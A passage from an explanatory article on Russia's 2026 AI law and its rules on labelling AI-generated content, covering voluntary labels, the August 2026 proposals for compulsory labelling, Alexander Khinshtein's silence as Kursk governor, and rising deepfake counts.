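- Owners of websites, apps and other services with more than 500,000 users a day in Russia must let people show the warning on material they post to their personal pages.

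Nobody has to use either tool. The labelling rules take effect on 1 March 2027, six months after the law's general provisions. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for violations, so it is unclear what would happen to a platform that failed to provide the tool.

Mandatory labelling does not cover text, so a news site can publish an article written entirely by AI without telling anyone, which was Boyarsky's original complaint. RIA Novosti reported that the user and the model's provider settle the label's format in their agreement. The label may therefore vary from one service to another, and viewers could have to recognise several different labels.

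The definition of a large foundation model creates another gap. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), such a program must perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This sensibly excludes most photo filters and noise removers, but it probably also excludes specialised voice-cloning programs, many of which are smaller and do only one thing.

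A voluntary label is still somewhat useful to honest authors, and Grigorenko's office expected demand for it in the media, education and advertising. Experts consulted by the radio station Business FM thought the measure could encourage self-regulation but would not solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud by itself.

### The proposals of August 2026

Attempts to restore a compulsory label began within a month of the signing. On 17 August four deputies, Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveyev, introduced bill No. 1317978-8, which RIA Novosti described as coming from the Communist faction. The bill would require anyone who provides access to a large foundation model to label material that people create or alter with it. The government would decide the label's format, content and placement, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

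A day later CNews reported on a different plan, citing Vedomosti. A working group of the presidential council on civil legislation had drafted amendments to the new AI law and the Civil Code that would make users label the images, audio and video they generate. The state would set the label's format, but the draft did not yet define liability for omitting it. The council had earlier criticised the government's first draft of the AI law.

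The Communist bill is the more practical of the two because it puts the duty on providers, which avoids both the detection problem and the 2025 bill's confusion over who has to act. It is also closer to the Chinese and European rules. It would do little about foreign services or models that people run at home, as was true of Nemkin's 2024 plan. The working group's plan would in principle reach the users of those systems, but it relies on them to report themselves, and without a penalty they would have little reason to do so.

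Neither proposal is known to have advanced by early December 2026. On 16 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta announced an interview with Dmitry Shatunov, a member of the newly elected Duma's committee on digital development and AI, and still described labelling under the coming rule as optional for authors. On 24 November, the Communist deputy Alexander Ivachev told Life.ru that Russia needed compulsory labels on AI-made photos and videos. Life.ru's caption disclosed that the article's illustration was made in ChatGPT, although no Russian law required this.

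### Khinshtein as governor

Khinshtein has made no known public remark about labels or deepfakes since he left the Duma in December 2024, including on the labelling bill, the AI law and the proposals of August 2026. He was still governor of Kursk Oblast in October 2026, when Argumenty i Fakty reported his return to the region after medical rehabilitation. A governor has no vote in the Duma, so his silence is weak evidence of whether his views have changed.

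The problem he described in February 2024 has grown a great deal since then. The non-profit Dialog Regions identified 24 deepfakes in the Russian segment of the internet in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last three months. Izvestia put the number at about 900 by September 2026. These counts cover only fakes that somebody noticed, so better monitoring may explain part of the rise. Izvestia also reported that recent prominent cases had involved the heads of Russian regions, a group that now includes Khinshtein.
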